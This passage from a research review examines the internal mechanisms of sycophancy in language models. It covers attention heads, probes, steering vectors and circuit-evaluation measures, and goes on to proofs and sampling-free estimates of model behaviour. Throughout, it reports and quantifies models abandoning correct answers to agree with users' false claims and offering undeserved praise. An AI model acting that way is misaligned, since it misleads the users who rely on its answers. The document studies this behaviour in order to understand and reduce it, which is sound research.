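For an input *x*, let *k*(*x*) be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the user's answer when the prompt leaves out the user's opinion, and let *o*(*x*) be how far adding that opinion shifts the preference toward the user's answer. The model gives the user's answer when *o*(*x*) is larger than *k*(*x*).

| Question | Preference for the right answer, *k* | Shift from the opinion, *o* | Result |
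|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | caves |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | resists |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | resists |

The study would include only question 1. On question 2, the opinion heads may be just as active, but the model's knowledge outweighs them. On question 3, the knowledge is no stronger than on question 1, but the opinion has less effect, perhaps because the opinion heads are less active or because there is a stronger signal that the claim is false, like the one Pandey found. A circuit found only on health questions can't show which of these explains why a model defers on health but not on history.

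Behavioural evidence supports a role for *k*, since users' opinions have more effect on questions where a model's answers already vary. But some models also switch to the user's opinion on questions they had answered the same way every time, so *k* is probably not the whole explanation.

In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) compare caving with resistance. They gave five models MMLU questions along with a wrong claim from an invented expert, and used gradients to estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to the chosen answer. In 29 of 30 set-ups, the expert's text had a larger share when the model caved than when it resisted. However, much of this difference may be built into the measure. When the model caves, the chosen answer is the one the expert named, so naming it counts as a contribution,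 whereas when the model resists, contributions are measured for a different answer, which the expert never mentioned. Estimating contributions to the same quantity in both cases, the logit of the expert's answer minus that of the correct one, would avoid the problem.

Researchers could make that comparison with little change to the patching method. They could calculate the normalised logit difference for any question on which the opinion measurably shifted the logits, even if the answer stayed the same. Multiplying this difference by the size of the shift would show whether the opinion heads contribute less when the answer does not change, or contribute as much but are outweighed by the model's stored knowledge.

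## Is there one mechanism behind sycophancy or several?

A model can drop a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one, or when the user only asks "Are you sure?" *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* lists these among several distinct forms of sycophancy. Praise differs from both even more than they differ from each other. There are still good reasons to look for a common cause. A vector computed from multiple-choice opinion questions also changes how sycophantic a model's free-text replies are, and one cause would be a much simpler explanation than a separate cause for each behaviour.

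*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people's ratings of chatbots form three dimensions (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement), with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62. One general factor explained about 70% of the variance in total scores. However, the study compared a highly sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, and that difference alone would make the three dimensions correlate.

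The opposing view is that "sycophancy" names a result that unrelated processes can produce. A steering vector might reduce several sycophantic behaviours even if their causes differ, just as paracetamol lowers a fever whatever caused it.

### What would count as one mechanism?

Two behaviours share one mechanism in the fullest sense if they use the same components, respond the same way to the same interventions, and vary together across prompts and models. Any of these conditions can hold without the others.

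Sycophantic behaviours can share components that aren't specific to sycophancy, such as the attention heads that retrieve an answer to any question. An overlap between caving and flattery is therefore little evidence of a shared sycophancy mechanism unless it exceeds the overlap between caving and some unrelated task.

Interventions give stronger evidence. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses double dissociation, a test from cognitive science in which two processes count as distinct if researchers can impair each one while leaving the other intact. Both results are necessary, because if a vector reduces praise but not caving, caving may just be harder to reduce.

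Shared variation is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence for a single mechanism. If models that give in to users more often also flatter them more, one mechanism could produce both behaviors, or training could have rewarded both and strengthened two separate mechanisms.

### Agreement and praise

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement with genuine agreement and with praise. They sorted replies by whether the model gave the user's answer and whether that answer was right.

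| | Model's answer is correct | Model's answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the user's answer | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model gives another answer | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

Agreement is sycophantic if the user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also says 5, and genuine if both say 6. The researchers separately varied whether the reply contained praise. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor so that calling a question about 18 − 12 brilliant would be plainly undeserved praise.

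They built nine datasets, one of simple arithmetic and eight of factual statements, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They kept only items the model knew, which required, among other things, that it answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples. For each behaviour and dataset, they computed the difference in means between replies that showed the behaviour and all the others. They then found the main direction shared by the nine results for each behaviour.

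In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both of them at every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The fall to 0.07 doesn't require two kinds of agreement, though. Suppose one number in the activation records whether the model agrees, with strength *a*, and another records whether the user's claim is true, with strength *b*. If the four kinds of reply are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to (*a*, *b*) and the one for sycophantic agreement to (*a*, −*b*). Their cosine is

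$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

This is 1 when the model doesn't yet represent whether the claim is true (*b* = 0), and 0.07 when *b* is about 93% of *a*. The model could therefore use one agreement signal throughout and add information about the claim's truth in its middle layers.

Steering tests whether the directions affect behaviour. The table gives the average change in the targeted behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviours in brackets.

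| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The starting rates could explain why these effects look highly selective for the two kinds of agreement. Before steering, the model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single mechanism for agreement would have given the same results. Strengthening it would make the model accept false claims, but acceptance of true claims couldn't rise any further. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims, with almost no room for acceptance of false ones to fall.

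The separation of praise from agreement is more convincing, because steering towards praise could have made the model accept false claims and mostly didn't. But the researchers had themselves inserted the praise into the replies, and they measured the effect of steering by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are". The results show that flattering language has its own direction, but they are weaker evidence of what leads a model to flatter someone in an ordinary conversation.

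Less controlled benchmarks avoid the problem with starting rates. On questions about common misconceptions from SycophancyEval, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's unsteered replies agreed with misinformation and 6.2% agreed with a true claim. The sycophantic vector changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement, and the genuine vector changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as sycophantic agreement. A single mechanism could hardly produce the second result, because there was much more sycophantic agreement to change. This is probably the study's best evidence that the two are separable, although the study didn't limit these questions to ones the model knew the answers to.

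SYCON-Bench tests conversations in which the user keeps pressing the model for several turns. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed new vectors from the model's replies on this benchmark. Steering with the sycophantic vector made the model first give in 0.26 turns earlier, on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine vector. The number of times the model changed its position rose by 0.14 with the sycophantic vector and 0.10 with the genuine one. The two vectors therefore had nearly the same effect on that measure, and neither affected praise.

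A single sycophancy vector can work even if the behaviours are separate, because a difference in means over mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each behaviour. The vector from pooled sycophantic and factual agreement is an example. Steering with a general sycophancy vector therefore can't show how many mechanisms there are.

### False claims and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself have more than one mechanism. Baez and colleagues compared conversations in which the user makes a false claim and the model corrects it with conversations in which the user states a strong opinion and the model stays neutral. In both, the user then pushes back, and the model either gives in or keeps to its position. For each kind of conversation, they collected 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't, matched for length, and trained probes to tell them apart.

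The table shows how well each probe worked on both kinds. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| False claims | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
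| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | False claims | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | False claims | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinions | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Gemma seems to represent sycophancy about false claims and sycophancy about opinions in much the same way, while Llama seems to represent them separately. The cosine between the two steering vectors is 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. The separation in Llama was incomplete, though. Steering with the matching vector moved the rate of giving in by 22 points on false claims and 59 on opinions, but steering with the other kind's vector still moved it by 11 and 19.

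The last two rows make the answer less clear, because in Llama a single probe trained on both kinds worked as well as two separate ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements almost entirely failed to detect sycophantic lying, defined as switching from the model's own answer to the user's. Yet a probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood detected each of them. The paper concludes that general and specific directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one kind of falsehood may pick up a mixture of the two.

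They also show that ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading, because it gives equal weight to parts of the activation that barely vary. Their alternative weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

For example, the probe directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first coordinate of the data has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is 91/109, or about 0.83, and the probes would rank most examples similarly. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The values of −0.11 and 0.07 above are ordinary cosines, so they may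 understate how much the behaviours share.

However, a direction can detect two behaviours without being part of a common cause. If the signals lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) can detect both even if the model never combines them. Ying and colleagues found that steering along a general truth direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along specific directions improved them. They suggest that the model may encode the general direction without using it.

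### Three motives for agreeing

People may agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid a quarrel. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for counterparts of these motives in Gemma-2-9B. They wrote a fixed system prompt for each motive and one for a balanced, honest person, then combined all four prompts with 948 situations where someone faces social pressure to agree.

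The resulting replies were hard to tell apart. Asked which instruction the model had received, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly from five options 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It recognised an explicitly unsycophantic character in 92% of cases, approval-seeking in 72%, warmth in 49% and conflict-avoidance in only 19%. But linear probes on the model's activations separated the conditions perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer the study examined.

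The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on about 3,000 labelled activations, while the judge received no training examples. The probe also used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Every prompt for a given motive contained the same character description, so the probe only had to detect which description was present. It might well have separated three unrelated characters just as easily.

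Jain and colleagues anticipated this objection and wrote 80 new scenarios without any character description, 20 for each motive and 20 neutral ones. New probes separated the three motives with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each motive had its own kind of situation: warmth went with a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, approval-seeking with a chance of status or reward, and conflict-avoidance with someone hostile. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the situation, such as an angry boss, regardless of what the model was about to do.

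The researchers also applied the original probe to the new scenarios. Its accuracy at layer 18 was 35%, about chance. When they standardised the two sets of activations separately, accuracy was 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22. Something therefore carries over from the descriptions to the scenarios, but it could be the subject matter. The conflict-avoidant description mentions backlash and confrontation, and the matching scenarios are about these too.

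A simple control would be to run the same scenarios with the study's instruction not to be sycophantic, under which the model rarely gives in. If a probe trained on the ordinary runs still sorted the scenarios by motive, it would be detecting the situation rather than a mode of sycophancy.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used activations from just before the reply to detect pushback in the prompt and to predict whether the model would give in. They detected pushback perfectly in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, but their best AUROC for predicting whether the model would give in on held-out questions was 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. High accuracy at detecting what is in the prompt is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found what produces the response.

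### What sycophancy shares with lying

Pandey looks for components that sycophancy shares with other tasks. The study ranks attention heads by how much their output changes between a user's wrong opinion and a correct one, and again by how much it changes between a false statement and a true one. In 12 models from five developers, between 40% and 87% of the top heads were on both lists (median 67%). Chance would produce an overlap of about one head per model.

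In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads matched. There were also 13 matching heads in a comparison task that still required judging correctness, but only 5 in one that didn't. This supports the idea that the heads signal that a statement is false, whoever makes it.

The paper calls this a shared sycophancy-lying circuit, but in its main "lying" task the model only judges whether a statement is true. Pandey also compared sycophancy with lying on instruction in seven models, where the overlap ranged from 25% to 74%.

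The falsehood signal can't by itself explain how sycophantic a model is. Llama-3.3-70B, a version of Llama-3.1-70B with updated post-training, had a sycophancy rate of 3.5%, compared with 39% for the earlier model. Yet the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72. Presumably the rest of the network used the signal differently. Silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy sharply in Gemma-2-2B but lowered it by 61 points in Qwen3-8B. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect, perhaps because larger models have more backup pathways.

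When users stated opinions that had no right answer, many of the same heads were among the most important. But the direction these heads wrote was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors (the absolute cosine was below 0.14), so the two kinds of agreement use different signals.

Pandey seems to disagree with Ying and colleagues about whether sycophancy resembles other falsehoods. Pandey's sycophancy probes detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Ying and colleagues found almost no transfer in the finished models. Pandey attributes the difference to how each study constructed its probes. The labels also differ, which may matter more. Pandey trained probes to detect whether the user was wrong, while Ying and colleagues trained theirs to detect whether the model had abandoned its own answer to agree. A model correcting a mistaken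 user would therefore count as a positive example in Pandey's study but not in the other.

### Sycophancy as a combination of traits

A compromise is that sycophantic behaviours are different mixtures of the same ingredients. Jain, Yost and Abdullah had proposed this a year earlier in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*. They took their ingredients from HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits, and suggested writing a sycophancy vector as a weighted sum of trait vectors:

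$$v_{\text{syc}} \approx \sum_j \beta_j v_j$$

One recipe for flattery combines flexibility and liveliness with a lack of fairness. A recipe for agreeing out of fear combines forgiveness and fearfulness with a lack of creativity.

The evidence so far is preliminary. Each vector was built from 200 contrasting pairs in models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The sycophancy vector aligned most with the one for extraversion and hardly at all with those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. Enthusiastic wording in both sets of examples could explain the match with extraversion, and the researchers want more varied examples to keep the vectors from becoming entangled.

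The weights β also can't be read off the cosines when the traits overlap. Suppose extraversion is (1, 0), agreeableness is (0.6, 0.8) and sycophancy is (0, 1). Sycophancy then has a cosine of zero with extraversion, yet it equals 1.25 times agreeableness minus 0.75 times extraversion. To test the proposal, researchers would need to add such a mixture to a model's activations and check whether it produces the predicted kind of sycophancy on new prompts more reliably than other mixtures do. The researchers planned such experiments but had not yet run them. In their later study, they used personality traits to write the character descriptions, so the results don't show that a model builds sycophancy from trait directions.

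### One mechanism at one level, several at another

The number of mechanisms found can depend on which layer is studied. When Vennemeyer and colleagues deleted the directions for genuine agreement from Qwen3-30B's activations, sycophantic agreement became harder to detect in roughly the first ten layers but not in later ones. A researcher who studied only one layer would therefore find a single agreement signal at layer 5 but two directions at layer 25.

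Studying heads and studying directions can also lead to different conclusions, because one head can write different information on different prompts. Jain and colleagues tested 96 heads and found 26 whose removal disrupted the warm character more than the approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding ones, but none specific to either of those two. The three characters mostly used the same heads, even though probes could separate them perfectly. The amount of overlap also depends on how researchers rank heads. Pandey found that in Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and judging falsehoods shared 21 of their top 32 heads when heads were ranked by how much their output changed, but only 3 of 15 when they were ranked by the effect of patching.

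Models also differ, as the contrast between Gemma and Llama on false claims and opinions shows. Aamir and Bin Adil found that Qwen2.5-1.5B switched from a right answer to a wrong one 50% of the time when the user asked "Are you sure?" and 38% of the time when the user said that the answer was upsetting. Llama-3.2-1B showed the opposite pattern, switching 38% of the time after the question and 52% of the time after the emotional appeal. If models differed only in the strength of a single tendency to defer, the same kind of pressure should work best on all of them.

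A reversal like this is compatible with a common mechanism later in the model's computation. A model could have separate detectors for a user naming an answer, expressing doubt or appealing to emotion, all feeding one process that makes it cave, and praise could have a separate output. Removing a detector would then stop the model from caving under one kind of pressure, while removing the common process would stop it under all three. Researchers would therefore report several mechanisms if they studied the detectors but only one if they studied the common process.

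Testing whether sycophancy has one mechanism or several would require running every intervention on every behaviour in the same model. The prompts should elicit each behaviour about half the time, so that an intervention could raise or lower its rate. Vennemeyer and colleagues' design comes closest, but on their main datasets the model almost never agreed with a false claim until they steered it.

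## How much of a trait does a mechanism account for?

In a test by Chen and colleagues that used only prompts on which Llama-3.1-8B caves, patching four opinion heads stopped most of the caving. This does not show what share of the model's sycophancy those heads produce. When researchers call a set of components "the mechanism" behind a trait, they could be making any of four claims.

| Claim | Meaning | Test |
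|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The mechanism alone yields the trait | Keep the mechanism, neutralise the rest of the model and measure *T* |
| Necessity | Without the mechanism, the trait disappears | Ablate the mechanism and measure *T* |
| Completeness | Nothing else contributes | Ablate part of the mechanism in the whole model, do the same with the mechanism isolated, and compare |
| Specificity | Other behaviour doesn't depend on the mechanism | Ablate the mechanism and measure unrelated behaviour |

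A mechanism can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, the heads that retrieve answers to every kind of question are necessary for caving but not specific to it. A mechanism is also incomplete if it leaves out parts that work against the trait, such as a signal that the user's claim is false. In isolation, it would cave more often than the whole model does.

### Backup components

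Ablation can mislead researchers about whether a mechanism contributes to a trait, because another mechanism may take over when the first is removed. Similarly, if someone cut a hospital's mains power and the lights stayed on because a generator started, they might conclude that the mains had never powered the lights.

Suppose that, without head A or B, a model's logit for the right answer is 3 higher than its logit for the user's wrong answer. Head A adds 4 to the logit for the user's answer, so the model gives that answer. Head B, in a later layer, adds nothing while A is active but adds 4 to the same logit when A is inactive.

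| Intervention | A adds | B adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | caves |
| Remove A | 0 | 4 | caves |
| Remove B | 4 | 0 | caves |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | resists |

Head A causes all the caving in the intact model, yet it fails the necessity test. The sufficiency test is also misleading, because isolating B makes it add 4 and the model caves, although B did nothing in the intact model. Removing both heads shows that the pair matters, but not which head caused the caving. The researcher can find out by removing one head while holding the other at its intact-model value. Removing A with B held at 0 stops the caving, while removing B with A held at 4 does not.

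The completeness test would also reveal B. If A were the whole mechanism, removing it should have the same effect in the isolated mechanism as in the whole model. But removing A from the isolated mechanism leaves nothing, so the model resists, while the whole model still caves without A. Whether B belongs in the explanation depends on what the explanation is for. A alone explains why the model caves now, but a developer who wants to stop the caving has to address both heads.

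### Coverage

Coverage turns the necessity test into a number. It is the share of a trait score, above a baseline, that disappears when the researcher removes the proposed mechanism:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{baseline}}}$$

The baseline is the score the model would get without the trait. For sycophantic agreement, a natural choice is the rate at which the model gives the same wrong answer when the user has not suggested it.

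Suppose a model gives in to the user on 60% of prompts where the user states an opinion and on 60% of prompts where the user only pushes back, compared with a baseline of 10%. Ablating some heads lowers the rate to 10% on the stated-opinion prompts but leaves it at 60% on the pushback prompts.

| Prompts | *T* before | *T* after | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion only | 0.60 | 0.10 | 100% |
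| Pushback only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Equal mix | 0.60 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 90% stated opinion, 10% pushback | 0.60 | 0.15 | 90% |

The heads do exactly the same thing in every row. Only the mix of prompts differs, so a coverage figure means little unless the researcher also states *D*. If kind *k* has weight $w_k$, a score $e_k$ above its baseline and a coverage of $c_k$, the overall figure is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, e_k\, c_k}{\sum_k w_k\, e_k}$$

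Coverage therefore depends more on the kinds of prompt where the trait is strong. If the model had caved on only 20% of the pushback prompts, coverage over the equal mix would be 0.25/0.30, or 83%. Training that reduced caving under pushback would raise the heads' coverage without changing the heads.

In Chen and colleagues' figures for Llama, at least one stated wrong opinion flipped the model's answers to 32.8% of the questions it could answer, and bare doubt flipped 38.6%. Suppose patching the opinion heads prevents 86.5% of the flips due to stated opinions, as it did on the selected prompts, and none of the flips due to doubt. With a baseline of zero, patching would prevent roughly 40% of flips across an equal mix of the two kinds of pressure. The true figure could well differ because some heads contribute under both.

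Coverage also depends on the baseline. In the equal mix above, a baseline of zero instead of 10% would lower coverage from 50% to 42%. Coverage can also be high because the ablation damaged the model generally. With the 10% baseline, an ablation that reduced the model to gibberish would bring *T* to zero, for a coverage of 120%. A researcher can estimate the effect of general damage by ablating the same number of randomly chosen components of the same type. If that takes *T* from 0.60 to 0.50, then 20 points of any coverage figure may be unrelated to the mechanism.

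### Averages that hide failures

A common measure of sufficiency is faithfulness, which compares the output of an isolated circuit with that of the whole model. Researchers usually average it over a dataset, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the output is measured as the logit of the user's answer minus the logit of the correct answer. On four prompts, the whole model scores 2 each time and the circuit scores 4, 4, 2 and −2. Both average 2, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful. But on the last prompt, the circuit gives the correct answer while the whole model gives the user's. If that prompt is the only one about history, the circuit explains none of the model's deference on history.

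The result can also depend on whether a researcher averages the scores before or after dividing. If the model scores 10 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 10 and 0, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 91%, but averaging the ratios for each prompt gives 50%. They can avoid both problems by also reporting how often the circuit and the model give the same answer, separately for each kind of prompt.

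The circuit a researcher finds depends on the method used to find it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) cite earlier work by Joseph Miller and colleagues showing that standard measures of circuit quality can be fragile, and compare two methods of finding circuits. EAP-IG is a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over points between the two prompts' activations. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves the total attribution from one layer to the next. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

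Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. The circuits that the methods produced for a single task shared 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit, while the circuits that EAP-IG produced for two different tasks shared 56%.

### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Li and Subramani designed their study to test two properties that necessity and sufficiency don't cover. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same components recur from one example of a task to the next. It is specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit would. An explanation of a disposition needs consistency because the disposition spans many inputs. It also needs specificity, since components that every task uses explain little about the trait.

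The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, working out which person in a sentence receives something, copying a colour from the prompt, and answering an easy and a hard set of school science questions. None of them was about sycophancy. The five models tested had 2 to 4 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's components and, in the main analysis, kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. They did this twice, once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons inside the MLPs.

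| Components | Method | Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit, compared with other tasks' (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse was true of neuron circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

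The size of the components probably explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, and only 26 of them are MLP blocks. The top 10% is about 23 components. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits, so a circuit of that size may contain most of the model's MLP blocks, and removing those would harm performance on almost any task. Li and Subramani got similar results when they replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. But the conclusion applies less clearly to a small set of attention heads.

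Li and Subramani also compared circuits across tasks and found that all six EAP-IG circuits in Llama 3.2 3B shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task. Li and Subramani interpret these heads as general-purpose components, and add that such sharing may be a strength of the models because reusable operations could help them generalise.

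Addition was the only task whose exclusive components were specific to it. Ablating the components in addition's circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining tasks, ablating the exclusive components reduced performance on other tasks about as much as on the tasks they belonged to, or more.

A component can also recur across examples without being necessary for the behavior. The same heads and MLP blocks recurred in the Boolean logic circuits, but ablating them reduced accuracy little more than ablating random components did.

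Li and Subramani conclude that controlling a model's behaviour through circuits is not precise. Methods that edit particular weight matrices to change one fact may also change other behaviour that uses the same matrices. They say this applies less directly to methods such as steering, which change a direction in activation space.

The opinion heads did better on a narrower test, since ablating any one of them reduced accuracy on plain questions only slightly. A useful control, based on Li and Subramani's design, would be to ablate the circuits for addition and Boolean logic and see whether caving falls as much as it does when the opinion heads are ablated.

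### Deriving the average

Removing a mechanism shows how far the trait score falls without it. A stricter test is to derive the score from the mechanism and compare it with the measured one. (Averaged influence can't do this, because it describes how the score would respond to a small change.)

In the earlier account, a model caves whenever the shift due to the user's opinion exceeds its preference for the right answer. If that preference is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 6 logits and a standard deviation of 2, and the shift is always 5 logits, the model should cave on 31% of questions. If it actually caves on 45%, the account is incomplete, even if removing the opinion heads stops all the caving.

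This calculation still takes the distribution of preferences from a sample of questions. Some researchers try to derive a model's average behaviour from its weights instead. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The researchers wanted to use their understanding of how the models work to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with much less computation.

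The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A proof based on this account assumes the worst case for every part the account leaves out, so the bound holds however those parts behave. The table shows averages over 151 trained models.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
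|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full interpretation without the "mean+diff trick" | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences related to them. The third also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

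The mean+diff trick uses knowledge of a model's structure to improve a bound. Suppose two parts of the model contribute to a score, and both depend on the same token. For one token they contribute 0 and about 10, and for another they contribute 10 and about 0, so the total is always about 10. A proof that takes each part's minimum separately gives a lower bound of about 0, because it combines values from different tokens. If the second part varies mainly with the token, the proof can add that part's average for each token to the first part before taking the minimum. Only the small remaining variation then needs a separate worst-case bound.

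Across models, more faithful interpretations gave tighter bounds. One of the shorter proofs treats the head's attention as depending only on the size of the number, and its bound was tighter for models in which this was closer to true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs for grading explanations, using the tightness of the bound to measure accuracy and the length of the proof to measure simplicity.

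The main obstacle is noise from small unexplained errors. Gross and colleagues found that these errors were harmless in practice but grew rapidly when the proof had to assume they combined in the worst possible way. If 100 independent errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is typically about 10 in size, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. A network with many layers has many more places for this to happen.

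Later researchers extended the method to modular addition and other group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main barrier to applying it to larger models is that people still write the proofs by hand. The paper proposes building proofs from crosscoders, which learn sparse features of a model's activations. A related approach uses neural network verification software to find circuits with guarantees, for instance that a circuit agrees with the model throughout a continuous region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both approaches currently work only on small models.

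### Estimating without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded Gross and colleagues' project, seeks an accurate estimate instead of a proof. Its goal, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025), is to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling would with the same amount of computation. The estimate must be "mechanistic", a term ARC admits it can't define formally. Roughly, the estimate must be derived from the network's structure, without assuming that the network behaves on untested inputs as it did on tested ones.

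Knowing the structure behind a rare behavior could greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate its probability. Suppose a harmful reply requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸, instead of drawing the about 10¹⁸ samples needed to see the event even once.

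ARC conjectures that a suitable estimator exists for every network architecture, provided it receives a short explanation of the particular network. If *f* is the network's output and ε² is one divided by the number of samples that the same computation would buy, the estimate should satisfy

$$\left(\text{estimate} - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}[f]$$

With 10,000 samples and a true caving rate of 30%, the right-hand side is 0.21/10,000, which allows an error of about half a percentage point.

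An explanation could meet this condition by stating the answer, so ARC requires the estimator to work, on average, for many randomly chosen contexts. For a trait, a similar requirement would be that an explanation predict the score for each kind of prompt as well as the overall score. If a model defers only on health questions, the explanation would have to predict a high score for health and a low one for history.

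The most developed results concern networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's mean output without running any inputs through it. The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out how each layer transforms it, through to the last layer, whose mean is the estimate. It describes each layer's activations by their means, variances and covariances, and by higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a normal distribution.

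The tests used MLPs with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the best methods were about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four, they were about 10 to 100 times better, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The theory predicts that wider networks would restore the advantage.

The methods worked especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, one version estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no cases. For a trait that matters even at a very low rate, such as encouraging a user's delusions, this would be a considerable advantage over sampling.

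But a random network has learned nothing and has no dispositions to explain. For trained networks, progress has been limited to tiny models. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has about 250 million times as many.

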